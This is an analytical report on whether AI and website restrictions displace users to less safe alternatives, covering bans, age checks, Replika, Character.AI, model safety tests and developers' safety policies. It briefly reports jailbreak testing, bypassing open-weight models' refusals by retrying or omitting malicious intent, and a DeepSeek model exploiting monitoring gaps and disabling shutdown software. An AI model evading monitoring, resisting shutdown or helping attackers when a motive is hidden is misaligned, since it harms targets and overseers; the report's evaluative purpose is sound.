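People who asked Grok ordinary questions probably reacted very differently from those who wanted deepfakes. The first group could switch to ChatGPT and lose little, while the second needed a VPN or another image generator that would make deepfakes. A fall in Grok's traffic, or a rise in a competitor's, would mostly reflect the ordinary users, although the governments were worried about the people who wanted deepfakes.

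Surfshark counted 14 government bans on ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek in 13 countries by February 2026. At least nine countries had restricted DeepSeek. Italy and South Korea did so nationwide, while the others barred it only from government systems or devices. Officials in those other countries can still use DeepSeek on their own phones, where their employers have no record of what they type. Surfshark also says DeepSeek seems popular in places where American chatbots are unavailable, but it gives no usage figures. If so, the American companies' own restrictions would be displacing users to DeepSeek.

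Bao and colleagues cite a Salesforce survey from November 2023, which found that more than half of those using generative AI at work used tools their employer had not approved. The figure is old, and it doesn't show how employees respond to a ban, since an unapproved tool may be one the employer forbade or one nobody asked about. Some of these employees may also have had no approved tool to begin with, in which case they were not displaced from one.

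On an employer's machines, a workplace ban is harder to get around than a national ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organizations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people may have circumvented the Italian ban mostly on private devices and home networks. Workplace bans are also hard to study, because a company's records would show use of the banned tool falling to zero even if every employee had switched to a personal account.

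### Age checks on adult websites

The best measurements of how people respond to an online restriction come from pornography. Since 2023, 25 US states have required adult websites to check visitors' ages with an identity document or something similar. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, responded by blocking visitors of all ages in most of those states. XVideos and XNXX, the next largest free video sites, changed nothing because states would struggle to enforce the laws against them.

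Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed about 555,000 phones and computers whose owners let the research company Comscore record their browsing. They compared the time people spent on adult sites in 15 states, before and after Pornhub closed there, with the time spent in states where it was still open. Comscore's software runs on the device, so it records visits made through a VPN. The user's location comes from Comscore's panel records, which a VPN cannot change.

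The table shows what had happened in the second month after the closures to the time people used to spend on the 25 largest adult sites:

| What happened to the time | Out of 100 hours | Share of time on sites that restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Was already on sites that never restricted access | 50 | – |
| Continued on restricted sites through circumvention | 30 | 59% |
| Moved to sites that did not comply | 10 | 21% |
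| Stopped | 10 | 21% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Users who got around the block stayed on the restricted sites. Those sites lost 20 hours, and about half of that time moved elsewhere, a diversion share of about 50%. Looking only at Pornhub, where time fell by 54%, would greatly overestimate what the laws achieved.

The time that moved went almost entirely to XVideos and XNXX, the best-known alternatives, which already had half of the viewing time. Brown and colleagues could also see visits to more than 200,000 other adult sites, and they found no meaningful shift to obscure ones. These findings don't support the assumption, often made by advocates of the displacement claim, that a restriction sends people to the worst alternatives.

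Web searches alone would have suggested a larger shift. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found that over three months, searches for a major site that had not complied rose by 48.1% and searches for VPN services by 23.6%. These increases show that people looked for a way around the laws, but they don't measure how much use moved. Brown and colleagues estimate that time on XVideos rose by about a third, but that only 10 of every 100 hours moved to other sites. The Italian searches for VPNs have the same limitation.

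Brown and colleagues inferred the 30 hours of circumvention from the time people still spent on the restricted sites, without observing VPN use directly. Some of that time may have gone to the page announcing the closure. Comscore also misses private browsing, which many people presumably use for pornography. Most visits to Pornhub come from phones, but 87% of the devices were computers. The split could therefore be different for users as a whole.

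The panel consists of adults, whereas the laws aim to protect children. The indirect evidence on minors is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 stopped less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave similarly. But computers in homes with children showed a larger fall than those in other homes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) finds that adults have turned to VPNs in some places but reports no such evidence for children. However, Brown and colleagues cite a survey in which Australian teenagers reported using VPNs to get around their country's social media restrictions.

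### How AI services differ from video sites

Pornhub's free videos require no account, so users can reach them with just a VPN. A chatbot provider can make circumvention harder by asking for a phone number or a payment card and suspending accounts that it catches. The trade in accounts that Bao and colleagues describe shows that determined users still get through, but many casual users would not pay the price.

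Users may switch providers more easily in AI, since many already use several services. The quality of the alternatives depends on the task. Most chatbots can draft a letter, but a programmer who needs a frontier model has only a few to choose from.

Because Pornhub chose to close entirely, adults in most of the affected states could not prove their age and keep using the site. If an AI provider offers an identity check instead of blocking everyone, some users will accept it, and fewer will circumvent the restriction or leave.

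Open-weight models have no real equivalent among video sites. A state could take XVideos to court, as Florida has since done, but it cannot withdraw a model that is already on someone's computer. The age-check study is therefore a good guide to how people divide their time among services that all need a website, but a weaker guide to the behavior of people willing to run a model themselves. Those people are few, but they include some of those most determined to avoid restrictions.

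### The end of erotic role-play on Replika

Some restrictions remove a feature but leave the service running. Replika offers an AI companion that remembers its user and can act as a friend, partner or spouse. Reuters reported that it had about 2 million users in early 2023, of whom 250,000 paid (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). Paying users could engage in erotic role-play with their companion.

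On February 3, 2023, the Italian authority that would soon ban ChatGPT ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, because children could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to the order. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Tong that neither the order nor pressure from investors had anything to do with the removal.

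De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika, covering January and February 2023:

| | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.1%) | 321 (3.3%) |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The removal almost certainly caused the rise in negative posts, because there was no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. The posts are much weaker evidence that customers left. Even if each of the 321 posts about refunds came from a different subscriber, those subscribers would make up only about 0.13% of those who paid. Someone can also demand a refund and keep using the app.

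Nobody seems to have counted how many users moved to another companion app, but posts and interviews contain hints of several reactions. Cheerful posts increased after the update, partly because people were sharing ways around the filter. Travis Butterworth, who had considered himself married to his Replika, met a woman on an internet forum who was mourning hers, and they began to role-play by text. Data on AI services would not show that he had replaced part of what he lost with a person.

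A user looking for another app would have found that Character.AI, an obvious choice, had also become stricter. Tong reported that it had recently removed pornographic content, although the company said it had never supported any. When several providers tighten their rules at about the same time, fewer users can avoid the restrictions by switching apps, and those who do may end up on smaller ones.

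Attachment could make displacement more or less likely. In a survey of 101 Replika users, De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The participants came from Reddit forums about Replika, so they were probably more attached than most users. A rival that offers erotic role-play still cannot offer the same companion and shared history, so people have a reason to stay and hope for a reversal, unless they feel that the companion they knew is already gone.

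On March 24, Replika let everyone who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version. As with OpenAI's return of GPT-4o, the most attached customers got back what a company had taken away. Newer users did not get the old version. Comparing how many people in each group still used Replika a few months later could have shown how many customers it lost because of the removal, but only the company had the records.

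### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk with millions of characters that other users have created. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused the company of endangering children, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day (Jones, *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*). Teenagers kept access to other features, including a new one called Stories, which KnowTechie compares to fan fiction.

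The ban affected many people. By March 2025, Americans who gave their age as under 18 had opened more than 2.1 million accounts, according to Képernyőidő's *Csődbe ment a Character.AI* (2026), a Hungarian article. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) cites a complaint by the state of Kentucky that gives a total of more than 21.6 million American accounts, so about one in ten belonged to a declared minor. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young users, points out that teenagers could easily sign up with a false age, so the true share was probably higher.

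Teenagers who lie about their age to get around the ban can end up less protected than before. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, Character.AI gave users who declared themselves minors restricted chat features and a daily time limit. A 15-year-old who now claims to be 20 avoids the ban but also loses those protections. False ages also distort the company's figures. Dataconomy reports that the number of users under 18 had already fallen noticeably after earlier safety measures. Some of them may have left, and others may have opened new accounts as adults.

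The evidence about where teenagers went is anecdotal. The forums covered by *Technically Love* (2026), a study of how people discuss romance with AI, include one on Reddit called CharacterAIrunaways. In the posts the study collected about filters, one user complained that the service now blocked even comforting messages, and people asked for alternatives. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI's users on Reddit, had a category for posts about moving to other platforms, including the tools users had built to help with the move. These tools suggest that some people wanted to take their characters with them, but they do not show how many did or how many were under 18.

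Other teenagers seem to have stopped, at least for a time. KnowTechie describes one who was angry about the ban but glad that an addiction might finally end. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who relied heavily on companion chatbots, some users supported stronger protection for minors but objected to losing emotional support overnight. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. If a provider offers neither, its most dependent users may have the strongest reason to look for another companion.

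KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. This does not settle the question either, because although losing teenagers may have contributed, the company also faced high costs and lawsuits. State attorneys general still cited more than 20 million monthly users in their notice to the bankruptcy court, according to Bot Mutiny.

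Users who find another companion may soon lose something there too. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of such changes across several platforms, lists the closure of the companion app Soulmate and a limit on Chai that left only the last 14 days of a conversation visible. When SpicyChat's iPhone app disappeared from Apple's store and later stopped working, users had to move to SpicyChat's website. Data on app use alone could make it look as if they had quit the service.

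A Chinese rule that took effect in July 2026 led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their companion apps, according to *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because the rule affected all these apps at once, users could not simply move from one to another, as they might have if a single company had acted alone. They could still turn to a general-purpose chatbot or run an open-weight model as a companion on their own computers. Stanciuc describes users' grief, but how many found a replacement is unknown.

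## How safe the alternatives are, and when displacement cancels a restriction's benefit

Researchers have estimated the diversion share in a few cases, but nobody seems to have measured the harm ratio for an AI service. Measuring it would require counting the harm people cause with each service, and most misuse leaves no public record of which model was used. The evidence on the alternatives is therefore indirect. Testers have checked what the models can do and how readily they comply with dangerous requests, and experts have graded the companies that make them.

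### Government tests of Chinese models

Much of the public testing comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 they tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

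ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target machine. The leading models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

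The other test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so most real companies would be harder to attack.

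K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, such as misuse filters, to measure their full ability. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities. A member of the public might get much less from the US models, which normally run with those safeguards on.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a better picture of what users can get. (Z.ai was formerly called Zhipu AI.) CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried them first plainly, then with public jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the same kind of skill without stating a malicious purpose. Someone planning an attack could apparently get help by leaving out the motive.

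GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so it is unclear how much they would help anyone do harm.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. For these safeguard tests, it used the public versions of the US models, with their filters on. This is the right comparison for someone who runs GLM-5.2 themselves. Z.ai's own service may have further filters, which CAISI did not test.

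Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals, often easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. CAISI judged in April 2026 that the model was about 8 months behind the frontier. In November 2025, it had found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Earlier that year, NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

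CAISI may be biased, since it belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as evidence that "American AI dominates". But a Chinese AI safety group has also found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's latest model. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still exploit gaps in monitoring and disable software meant to shut it down. Such failures could harm people who switched to DeepSeek for ordinary work.

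### How experts grade the developers

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. The grades follow the American school scale, from A (best) to F (fail).

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
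|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The lowest-rated companies come from three countries, so a user who leaves Anthropic for a less careful provider does not have to choose a Chinese one. The panel did not grade Moonshot.

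These scores don't show how much more harmful per use one company's models are than another's. Anthropic's score is almost six times DeepSeek's, but only nine of the 37 indicators concern current harms. The others cover matters such as governance and disclosure. Z.ai and Alibaba did much better on current harms than overall, and both beat Meta. Their overall grades suffered partly because neither had published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute says their ratings mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

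Z.ai has since taken at least one precaution of its own. In August, it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. The benefit seems to have been limited. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the research group later used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

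### How much closed models differ

A user who switches between closed models can also end up with a much less careful one. In March 2026, Petrova and Burden, in *The Missing Red Line*, tested how eight models behave when a business tells them to put sales ahead of customers' safety. In one scenario, the model works for a company that sells food supplements, and a customer asks whether a product is safe to take with their medication. The products with the highest margins are also the most dangerous.

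Petrova and Burden wrote 32 scenarios about health, finance, law, travel and shopping. They ran each scenario with five sets of instructions, ranging from neutral ones to an order to treat revenue as the only thing that matters. One AI model played the customer, and another scored the conversation from 1 (the seller protected the customer) to 10 (the seller fully carried out harmful instructions). A score of 7 or more counted as a severe failure.

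| Model | Type | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 17% |
| Mistral Large | Open-weight | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | Open-weight | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | Closed | 41% |

The two safest models and the two least safe were all closed. Grok told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. Gemini told a diabetic that a high-sugar supplement was safe. Most models were no more careful when the possible harm was greater, and five were significantly less careful.

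Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the answers, which could have biased the scores in its favor. But human raters largely agreed with its scores (a correlation of 0.84), and Petrova and Burden found almost no bias toward its own answers. They present the failure rates as results for the most extreme instructions, but the average scores they report at that level seem too high for those rates, so the table may also include conversations with milder instructions.

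In these results, the harm ratio depends heavily on which provider a user leaves. For this kind of harm, moving from GPT-5.2 to DeepSeek V3.2 would multiply the failure rate by about 15, while moving from Gemini 3 Pro to DeepSeek would slightly reduce it. The ranking might be different for other harms, because the victim in these tests is the customer, whereas someone who wants help with a cyberattack is trying to harm others.

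### How far open models lag behind

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from a few months to more than a year. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best open models trailed by an average of four months in early 2026, up from about three in October 2025. Epoch AI compares this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated longer gaps of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about six for GLM-5.2, which it considered similar to GPT-5.2.

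Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test, and its answers can leak into the training data. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
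|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| High school competition mathematics (public) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Fixing bugs in real programs (public) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

However, the private test is also one of the harder ones, and the best models all score close to 100 on the mathematics, so no gap could appear there.

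For cyberattacks, AISI found that the best open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months, so the gap may have stopped shrinking. AISI warned that its estimate did not show how soon open models would match the large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software vulnerability research, finds longer delays in practical work. Open models took up to 10 months to match the first leading systems at finding and confirming flaws, and up to 14 months to do so at an expert standard.

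Open models also make up for some of their weakness by being cheap. AISI calculated that an attempt at the simulated network attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at list prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help a lot if each has a small chance of success, but not if the attack requires a step that DeepSeek can never complete.

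### The break-even rule

These differences matter for a restriction only in combination with how many people move. Suppose that people use a service Q times before the restriction. A share d of that use then moves to an alternative, a share e stops, and the rest stays on the restricted service, through acceptance or circumvention. The expected harm per use is h_p at the restricted service and h_a at the alternative. The total harm is then

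before: Q × h_p

after: Q × [(1 − d − e) × h_p + d × h_a]

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

change in harm = Q × [d × h_a − (d + e) × h_p]

The restriction removes (d + e) × h_p of harm from the original service for each unit of use, and d × h_a reappears elsewhere. Total harm falls only if the second amount is smaller than the first. Dividing both by (d + e) × h_p turns this condition into

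[d ÷ (d + e)] × [h_a ÷ h_p] < 1

The first fraction is the diversion share and the second is the harm ratio. If half of the use a provider loses moves to an alternative, the restriction reduces harm as long as the alternative is less than twice as harmful. If 90% moves, the alternative must be less than about 1.1 times as harmful.

The age checks on adult websites provide real figures for the diversion share. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the largest adult sites, 50 were on sites that then restricted access. Ten of those hours moved to sites that did not comply and ten stopped, so d and e were both 0.2 and the diversion share was one half. The restriction therefore helped unless an hour on the other sites was more than twice as harmful. The table measures harm in units of one hour on a restricted site:

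| Harm ratio | Harm removed | Harm that reappears | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | +10 |

Most of the diverted time went to sites much like Pornhub, so a harm ratio above 2 seems unlikely for most viewers, but nobody has measured the ratio.

The 30 hours that stayed on the restricted sites don't affect the break-even point. Circumvention makes a restriction less effective, but it causes a net increase in harm only if it makes the remaining use more harmful. For example, a teenager who claims to be an adult on Character.AI loses the protections meant for minors. If the 30 hours became 10% more harmful, they would add 3 units of harm, and the benefit at a harm ratio of 1 would shrink from 10 units to 7. A restriction can also make the remaining use safer, as when an identity check discourages misuse by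 people who stay.

When users move to several alternatives, h_a is an average weighted by the share of use that goes to each. Lisk's estimates of how customers respond to prices suggest that for every 100 uses that leave a closed product, about 85 go to other closed products and 3 to open models. If each use of the original product caused one unit of harm, the 3 uses that move to open models would cause only 15 units even if those models were five times as harmful. The 85 that move to other closed products would cause 85 units if those products were as harmful as the original, and 170 if they were twice as harmful. When one provider acts alone, the safety of its closed competitors can therefore matter more than that of open models. This does not apply to requests that every closed provider refuses.

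### Ordinary users and people who intend harm

A single average can give the wrong answer when a few users cause most of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 990 ordinary requests a day and 10 from people planning attacks. An ordinary request does 0.01 units of expected harm and a malicious one does 10. After a restriction, the service loses 100 ordinary requests, of which 30 move elsewhere and do the same harm there. It also loses eight malicious requests, of which seven move to a service where each does 1.5 times as much harm.

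| | Ordinary requests | Malicious requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the service | 100 | 8 | 108 |
| Move elsewhere | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Diversion share | 30% | 88% | 34% |
| Harm removed | 1.0 | 80 | 81.0 |
| Harm that reappears | 0.3 | 105 | 105.3 |
| Change in harm | −0.7 | +25 | +24.3 |

The restriction increased harm overall, but someone who multiplied the overall diversion share of 34% by a harm ratio of 1.5 would get 0.51 and conclude that it had roughly halved the harm from the use it drove away. Applying the rule to each group separately and adding up the changes in harm avoids this mistake.

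The outcome depends just as much on how capable the alternative is. If a weaker alternative halved the harm from each malicious request, only 35 units of harm would reappear there, and the restriction would reduce total harm by about 46 units even though almost all the attackers who left had moved to it.

For people who intend harm, the harm ratio depends on how often each service helps them and how useful that help is. As a rough illustration using the ExploitBench scores, suppose that harm is proportional to the score, that a leading US model with no safeguards scores 76, and that Kimi K3 scores 32 and always helps. The harm ratio is then 0.42, so restricting the US model reduces harm even if every attacker moves to K3.

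Now suppose the US model already refuses nine out of ten such requests. Its expected harm per request is a tenth as large, so the harm ratio rises to 4.2, and a further restriction backfires if more than 24% of the malicious use it drives away moves to K3. A first safeguard on a powerful model is therefore much easier to justify than an extra restriction on an already strict service. But many of the attackers the strict service had been refusing would probably have moved before the extra restriction.

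Harm is unlikely to be proportional to a test score. An attacker who needs full control of a target would have got nothing from K3, which never achieved this on ExploitBench, so the harm ratio for that attacker would be zero. Someone who needs only a simple attack may find both models equally useful. The low price of open models can increase the harm done with them, because a user may replace one request to an expensive model with dozens to a cheap one. The rule can allow for this by including the harm from all those requests in h_a.

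The diversion share for people who intend harm is even less certain. Kireyev's study of refusals did not follow users to other services. OpenAI regularly reports on the malicious uses it has disrupted, but a provider's records don't usually show what people did elsewhere after it closed their accounts. To estimate the diversion share, providers would have to compare their records, or investigators would have to recover the attackers' records.

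### Uses that prevent harm

Many people who ask about software vulnerabilities want to fix them. Their h_p is negative, because each use prevents some harm. The short form of the rule then gives the wrong answer, because dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The full formula still works. Suppose a restriction drives away 20 requests from security engineers, each of which would have prevented 1 unit of harm. If 15 of them go to a model that is half as useful and the rest are dropped, the requests prevent 7.5 units instead of 20, so total harm rises by 12.5. A restriction that drives away both attackers and defenders could therefore fail to reduce harm even if no attacker found a good alternative.

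*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the benefits and downsides of withholding open weights, recommends a similar approach. Before claiming that a restriction gains time, people should name the groups it affects and list what each could use instead. They should then estimate how much ability each group would lose over a given period, and what protections defenders could put in place and by when.

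Timing matters because the alternatives keep improving. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. If an open model catches up after six months, a restriction may prevent attacks during those months and none afterward. The restriction can still have a lasting benefit if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that the gap between release dates differs from the time a particular group needs to find a substitute. A criminal might take weeks to get a new open model running, while a hospital might take a year to install a security fix.

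### Money, data and influence

Displacement can also cause later harm by strengthening a less careful company. The rule can include this harm by adding an amount g for each use that moves, so that h_a becomes h_a + g. Nobody has estimated g, but its most obvious source is revenue, and known prices give an idea of the scale.

In the third quarter of 2026, 1% of Anthropic's revenue was about $170 million, more than Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025, which CAISI puts at $105 million. But a customer who switches pays much less. If customers had spent all of that $170 million on text from Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens, the same amount of text from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at $4.40 would cost about $15 million, or 14% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Z.ai would receive even less if some customers ran the model on their own servers or paid another company to host it. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion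 in January to about $65 billion in July, so investors' expectations probably help it raise money more than displaced customers do.

When users leave a careful provider, its loss may matter more than the rival's gain. Taboga warns that companies that depend heavily on selling model access could see their profit margins shrink before they build other advantages, such as close customer relationships. A company under that pressure might spend less on safety, though it might cut something else instead.

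When users move to DeepSeek's own app, DeepSeek can learn from their conversations, but it learns nothing if they run its model on their own computers. Their former provider loses useful information either way, including examples of misuse that could have improved its filters.

Rivals can also influence a careful provider before any users leave. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If fear of falling behind competitors contributed to these changes, some of the harm from displacement came from the threat alone and would not appear in usage data.

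These slower effects could also reduce harm, in which case g would be negative. A company that gains users may become more careful because it comes under more scrutiny. DeepSeek's safety controls have improved and Z.ai has delayed a release, though outside pressure is not known to have caused either change.

How much the slower effects matter depends mainly on the diversion share. If half of the departing use moves to an equally safe service, g would have to equal the direct harm per use to cancel the restriction's benefit. If 90% moves, g would have to be only about 11% of that harm.

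## Safety policies that allow for displacement

Policymakers and providers can allow for displacement by keeping more users from leaving or by making the alternatives they switch to less harmful. A provider can also loosen its own safeguards when a rival's are weaker.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards a model needs before release. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The company would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

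The clause rests on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already available elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard turns away 100 malicious requests a month, each of which would have caused one unit of harm, and that 80 of them move to a rival's model. The rival then releases a much more capable model without safeguards:

| | Before the rival's release | After it |
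|---|---|---|
| Harm the safeguard removes | 100 | 100 |
| Requests that move to the rival | 80 | 80 |
| Harm per request there | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harm that reappears | 40 | 80 |
| Harm the safeguard prevents overall | 60 | 20 |

The rival's release removes two-thirds of the safeguard's benefit. But dropping the safeguard would still add 20 units of harm, because it would help people who would not have bothered to switch to the rival. OpenAI decides whether that is a meaningful increase.

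The promise to stay "more protective" may also be weak. OpenAI's announcement does not specify what its safeguards would be more protective than, though presumably it means the less careful rival's. If that rival blocks nothing, a safeguard that stops one malicious request in ten is more protective. And if every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

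Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. One advantage of the clause is that it obliges OpenAI to announce an adjustment, whereas a company with no such rule could loosen its safeguards quietly. The clause should also apply rarely. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critic's review of the new version, notes that the framework has only two risk thresholds, High and Critical, so a rival's model would presumably have to reach High before OpenAI could invoke the clause.

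### Anthropic's pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out the protections that each level of model capability would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections for the next level in place before its models reached it. At that time, the commitment applied regardless of what its rivals did.

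Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap and for risk reports that outsiders review. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework". The company had issued three more versions by the end of May.

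The executive applies the displacement claim to developers, reasoning that a company that pauses would only fall behind while another released the same dangerous models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle that can follow, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer trust companies' safety commitments at all.

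Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic's policies have always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). If she is right, the old pause commitment protected people less than its supporters believed.

A safety commitment that depends on what rivals do can work at least as well as an unconditional one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back because each expects the other to respond if it speeds up. A promise to pause if rivals also pause gives them a reason to slow down, provided that everyone can check who has paused. They have no such reason if the company promises to pause regardless, since they gain on it either way. Merely reserving the right to continue when others continue also gives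 them no reason to slow down, because the company hasn't committed to pausing if they do.

Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 shows that the company is still willing to slow down alone, at least for six weeks. This weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. But the delay was voluntary, so it gives outsiders less assurance than a promise would.

### Whether a careful developer should stay at the frontier

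Anthropic's leaders make a similar argument for building frontier models at all. They say powerful AI will arrive even if one developer abstains, because several can build it. If the most careful developer stopped, its customers, investors and staff would go to others. By continuing, it can study the most capable models, set an example for its rivals and have some influence on the law. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

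The evidence on users supports this argument only modestly. Lisk's estimates suggest that most of a closed provider's customers would move to other closed providers. Many of Anthropic's customers would probably choose OpenAI, which came second to Anthropic on the Future of Life Institute's safety index and did almost as well in Petrova and Burden's tests. So if Anthropic shut down, its customers' own use of AI might become only slightly more harmful. The case for staying depends much more on how the company uses its influence.

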